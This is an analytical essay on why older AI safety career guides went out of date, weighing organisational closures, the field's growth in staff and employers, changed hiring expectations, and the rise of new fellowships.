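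Gleave's guide contains an outdated example, but its advice about skills still applies. He divides technical research into four skills: software engineering, turning a research idea into a working model, choosing ideas and designing experiments, and theory. He gives MIRI's agent foundations research as an example of mostly theoretical work. MIRI has given up most of that research, but readers can still use the four skills to work out what a vacancy demands and whether they are suited to it.

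The 80,000 Hours review gives similarly durable advice on choosing a doctoral supervisor, which is to ask the supervisor's current and former students frank questions. Leike told undergraduates to choose a thesis by its supervisor, not necessarily its topic. A student can follow either piece of advice at universities that neither guide mentions.

If a guide leaves out names, newcomers cannot judge institutions they have never heard of. People with friends in the field would learn the names anyway, so omitting them would put everyone else at a disadvantage. Judging an institution also takes time and some knowledge of the subject, while Rogers-Smith's readers could apply for a grant in an hour or two because he had told them where to apply. Even an outdated name can be useful if it leads readers to a successor.

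A list of employers is useful to someone applying for jobs this month, who can check ten of them in an afternoon and loses little if two have closed. Readers planning several years of study have more use for ways to judge an employer, because the list may be quite different by the time they graduate.

An author can help later readers by giving a date and a reason for each organization a guide recommends. If a guide had recommended MIRI "for mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason, checked June 2022", a reader in 2026 would have known to ask whether MIRI still did that research, and to look for it elsewhere when the answer was no.

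## Were closures the main reason the guides went out of date?

Even a guide with a date and a reason for each recommendation could not include an employer that opened a year after it came out.

Closures and changes of direction are only one of four possible reasons the guides went out of date. The field also grew, so old guides leave out newer employers and programmes. Employers may have changed what they ask of applicants, and many authors stopped updating their guides.

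Each explanation should leave different evidence. If closures mattered most, many of the organizations on a 2022 list should have closed. If growth mattered most, most of those organizations should still exist, but most people in the field should work at ones that aren't on the list. If hiring requirements changed, readers could follow a guide's advice exactly, apply to the right employers and still be rejected. Comparing a maintained guide with an unmaintained one of the same age should show how much updating mattered. Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because an unmaintained guide stays accurate until the field changes.

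### Growth since 2022

Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the AI safety field twice. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many researchers each had from staff pages, lists of publications and answers from employees. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. He counted in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one.

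| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2022 estimate | About 300 | About 100 |
| Staff, 2025 estimate | About 600 | About 500 |
| Organisations, 2025 | 70, of which 67 active | 49 |
| Annual growth in organisations | 24% | About 30% |
| Annual growth in staff | 21% | About 30% |

McAleese calculated the growth rates by fitting curves to data from 2010 to 2025, so they do not exactly match the change between his two estimates. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, but he counted 604.

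Commenters said that some of McAleese's figures were too low and others too high. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do similar research under another name. The commenter also thought that many Chinese groups were missing, and that the center had about 18 technical staff rather than 10. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, said that the non-technical figures were too high, since perhaps a quarter of that centre's 25 people did relevant work. McAleese accepted both criticisms. The doubling of technical staff is probably about right, but much of the fivefold growth in non-technical staff may be due to overcounting.

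### Whether the count includes closures

McAleese's 2025 table of technical organisations gives a year of closure for three of them: MIRI, FHI and the Alignment Research Group at New York University, all in 2024. MIRI is still open, so McAleese in effect recorded its pivot by marking it as closed in the technical table and listing it again among the advocacy groups. His non-technical table has no column for closures.

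Three closures among 70 organisations is almost certainly an undercount, because a web search for AI safety organisations in 2025 will mostly find active ones. Ought, for example, is in neither table. Leaving out closed organisations also exaggerates the field's growth, because it makes the field look smaller in earlier years than it was.

The 2022 list is a better test, because McAleese made it before he could know which groups would last. Of its 21 technical groups, the 2025 table lists 17 as active, one of them apparently under the name of its head, and three as closed. It omits the last, a two-person group called Encultured AI, without explanation. If Encultured AI closed too, and if MIRI's pivot counts as a loss, the field lost four of the 21 groups in three years. Those four had 30 of the 197 researchers whom McAleese placed at named groups in 2022, about 15%.

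Even after a real closure, newcomers may be able to work with the same people. Sam Bowman led the New York group, and Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* names him as a potential mentor in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

AISafety.com's map of the field might provide a fuller record of closures. According to its launch announcement, *Map of AI Safety v2*, the map has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. But somebody has to notice that a project has ended before moving it there. In March 2026 the map still listed the New York group among empirical research organisations, although McAleese dates its closure to 2024.

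### What the 2022 guide leaves out

McAleese's two counts make it possible to compare the effects of growth and closures on Rogers-Smith's list of employers. Eight of the twelve employers appear in the 2022 count, and together they had 114 of the 197 researchers at named groups, or 58%. In 2025 all of the eight except MIRI were still doing technical research, but these seven had only 119 of 604 technical staff, or 20%.

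If MIRI had kept its ten technical researchers, the share would have been 21%. Almost all of the fall therefore comes from the growth of other employers.

Part of the drop also comes from McAleese's wider search in 2025, which found groups he had missed in 2022. Leaving those out raises the 2025 share to about 26%, still less than half its earlier level. His figures for the largest companies are also doubtful, since he counts only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. But adding another 100 people at those two companies would raise the share to only 31%.

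About 30 of the groups in the 2025 table began in 2023 or later. Two-thirds of them have five staff or fewer, so a newcomer loses little by not having heard of any particular one. Five are much larger:

- the UK AI Security Institute, with 50 people
- METR, with 31, and Apollo Research, with 19, which both test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour
- Goodfire, with 29, and Transluce, with 15, which both try to understand what happens inside AI models.

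Adding just these five to the guide would have raised its coverage from 20% to about 44%. Both figures are shares of existing staff rather than vacancies, but an organisation that has grown from nothing to 30 people in two years has probably hired more newcomers than an older one of the same size.

Closures and pivots did much more damage to advice that depended on a few institutions. MIRI's research guide prepared readers for one employer, so MIRI's pivot was easily the main reason it went out of date. Funding advice was also vulnerable, because there were few funders to name, and at least two of the five that Rogers-Smith named have ended. Closures and pivots partly explain why Todd's list is out of date. Three of its ten organisations have closed, pivoted or practically stopped hiring, but it also leaves out the same newer employers.

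### Organisations that never got going

In spring 2026 a MATS contractor tried to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. MATS owns the data, and the contractor expected it to publish a formal report later that year, but none seems to have appeared by early October. The contractor's personal notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, do not give totals, but they explain why such counts are difficult.

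The contractor kept finding websites that somebody had apparently set up with enthusiasm and then abandoned. The sites had a statement about the importance of the problem, a call for action and contact details, but no sign of later activity. The contractor gave Legal Safety Lab as an example but had since heard that it might be working quietly, so it is hard to tell from a website whether an organisation is active.

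These sites complicate the argument that closures were not the main reason the guides went out of date. Counting them overstates how many real employers the old guides have missed, but leaving them out omits many failures, since a project can fail without ever having had staff. The main guides mostly recommended better-established places, so they would have sent few readers to a site like this, though an author trying to cover the whole field today would come across them constantly.

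Staff totals can be inaccurate. Some people are counted more than once because they appear on the websites of several organisations, often because they helped to fund them, and some organisations spend only part of their time on AI. Information about an employer can also be scarce. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, had raised $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees, but the contractor found only a 217-word manifesto and a link for applications. A guide could name it as an employer but tell readers almost nothing about what they would do there.

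### How people get in now

Hiring requirements have changed too, although the main obstacle, a shortage of supervisors, is not new. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025. They described plenty of talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to hire turn most people away and look for those who can work with little supervision from the start.

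Rogers-Smith and 80,000 Hours had already noticed the shortage of mentors and managers in 2022 and 2023. The evidence that a newcomer needs to offer has changed more. The employers in the 2022 guide stressed tests of skill, such as writing a transformer or fixing a bug in a machine learning library. Teichman's interviewees relied most on having worked with the candidate, or on a reference from a researcher whose judgement they trusted. They found these more informative than qualifications, interviews or even publications. Academic references did not impress them, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

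AI coding tools have raised the standard further. Interviewees said experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept the design and build software that somebody later has to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. They also wanted what they called research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without constant guidance. This is harder to learn from a reading list than machine learning is.

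The large AI companies distinguish research on new safety methods from the work of building those methods into products without making the products worse in other ways. They mostly give the product work to engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. This is a separate barrier for outsiders, who have a better chance of a research post. Rogers-Smith did not distinguish between the two kinds of job when advising engineers, though the distinction may have mattered less in 2022, when the companies were much smaller.

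Teichman's report is limited because it summarises impressions from 23 conversations with people MATS chose, and it covers policy work less thoroughly than technical research. MATS also runs a fellowship and asks for donations in the report, so it has an interest in the finding that fellowships are an important way to recruit. But the finding is plausible. If employers want to see someone work before hiring them, a programme that lets a researcher watch a newcomer for three months gives them that chance. Some interviewees thought even three months was too short to tell who could work independently, while others wanted four-week trials so that they could see more people.

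Large companies now run fellowships of their own:

| | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Nearly five months, from 14 September 2026 | Four months, with new groups from late September 2026 |
| Applications | Closed on 3 May | Rolling |
| Support | Monthly stipend, computing power, mentors | $3,850 a week in the US, about $15,000 a month for computing, mentors |
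| Place | Berkeley or remote | Workspaces in Berkeley and London |

OpenAI's external AI safety research fellowship does not require any particular qualification, but it does ask for letters of reference. Anthropic's programme accepts people from outside the AI industry. These details come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) and from Business Today. Both programmes are newer than the main guides, so someone who relied on the 2022 list would not learn about either.

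By one estimate from the spring of 2026, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish one in 2026. That is about twice the number of people who worked in the field in 2025, by McAleese's count. Some will return to a degree or take a second fellowship, but many are presumably looking for jobs at organisations that say they can't supervise more juniors.

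MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. These results are encouraging for anyone who gets a place, but MATS collected the data itself, and it selects capable and committed people, many of whom might have found such work anyway. Its early participants also applied for jobs when fewer other fellowships existed. The results are therefore very weak evidence of a newcomer's chances after a shorter or less well-known programme, and they don't cover the many applicants who are rejected.

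Jobs outside technical research have different requirements. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs did not understand how governments work, and would learn this better from an internship in a government office than from reading. Organisations also struggle to fill senior operations posts, while most fellowships select for research ability. Impact Academy and similar groups help experienced professionals change careers, and the contractor who mapped the field thought that lawyers and actuaries could now be useful in it. The technical guides left most of this out on purpose, but the omission matters more now that perhaps almost half the field does work other than technical research.

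### Would updating have been enough?

Regular updates would have fixed most of the faults in the employer lists. Over three years, a technical guide would have needed a few entries removed or rewritten and about five large new employers added. That is perhaps a day's work each year, including checking who was hiring. Judged by the number of corrections, the lists went out of date mainly because the field grew, and the errors remained because nobody maintained the lists.

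The maintained 80,000 Hours review partly supports this. Unlike Rogers-Smith's original guide, it includes the AI Security Institute, but its editors missed the changes at Ought and MIRI. Closures and pivots may therefore cause a larger share of the errors in a maintained guide than in an abandoned one.

Outdated hiring advice is harder to correct. An author can learn from a website that Apollo Research exists, but has to talk to employers to find out that a trusted reference now counts for more than a publication. What employers say may also change quickly. When a reader asked how well an earlier MATS report from 2024 had held up, Teichman said he had not formally checked. His impression was that its broad categories of researcher were still useful, but that employers' priorities were moving away from people who mainly carry out experiments.

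### Whether outdated guides harmed readers

None of these studies measured the harm. McAleese and the contractor counted organisations, and Teichman interviewed employers rather than applicants. They did not ask newcomers which guides they had used or what happened when they followed the advice. A useful survey would also have to include people who gave up, who are much harder to find than people now working in the field.

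The clearest personal losses came from failed institutions rather than outdated guides. The Cambridge student had to leave a doctorate after losing an FTX grant, and nothing suggests that a guide was to blame.

In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez describes a more common difficulty from her own experience. She says some of the lowest points of her twenties came when she was applying for jobs in effective altruism. She urges listeners to move into AI safety because many organisations can't find enough suitable people, but warns that they may apply and hear nothing. Her colleagues who advise career changers find that people fairly often drop out once they see how much work is involved. An accurate list of employers would not have spared them that work, though an outdated one could add to it.

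Some bad entries are likely to do much more harm than others. Someone who follows an old link to the Long-Term Future Fund reads a closure notice and loses a few minutes, while someone who studied logic for years to join MIRI may have lost much more, even if the mathematics was interesting. Omissions could also do harm, but they would produce few complaints, because a reader who never hears about the AI Security Institute does not know that they missed a chance to apply. Personal accounts will therefore tend to make closures look more harmful, relative to growth, than they were.

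The contractor who mapped the field was much more positive about the 2022 guide. After finding it in 2026, the contractor imagined that people who had followed it at the time were now "some of the most impactful people in the world". They had entered the field when there were hardly any jobs and nobody knew how to prepare. Someone who was 20 then, with no technical skills, could now be a leading figure in alignment with a comfortable six-figure income.

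This is an opinion, and the contractor did not name anyone who had followed the guide. It is plausible for those who got in, because OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously and someone who started in 2022 could by now have the experience that Teichman's interviewees are short of. But it leaves out readers who applied and failed, or who spent their savings on private study and went back to their old jobs. Early readers also used the guide while most of its entries were still accurate, so their success would be weak evidence of how well it serves someone who finds it now and has to compete with thousands of people coming out of fellowships the guide does not mention.
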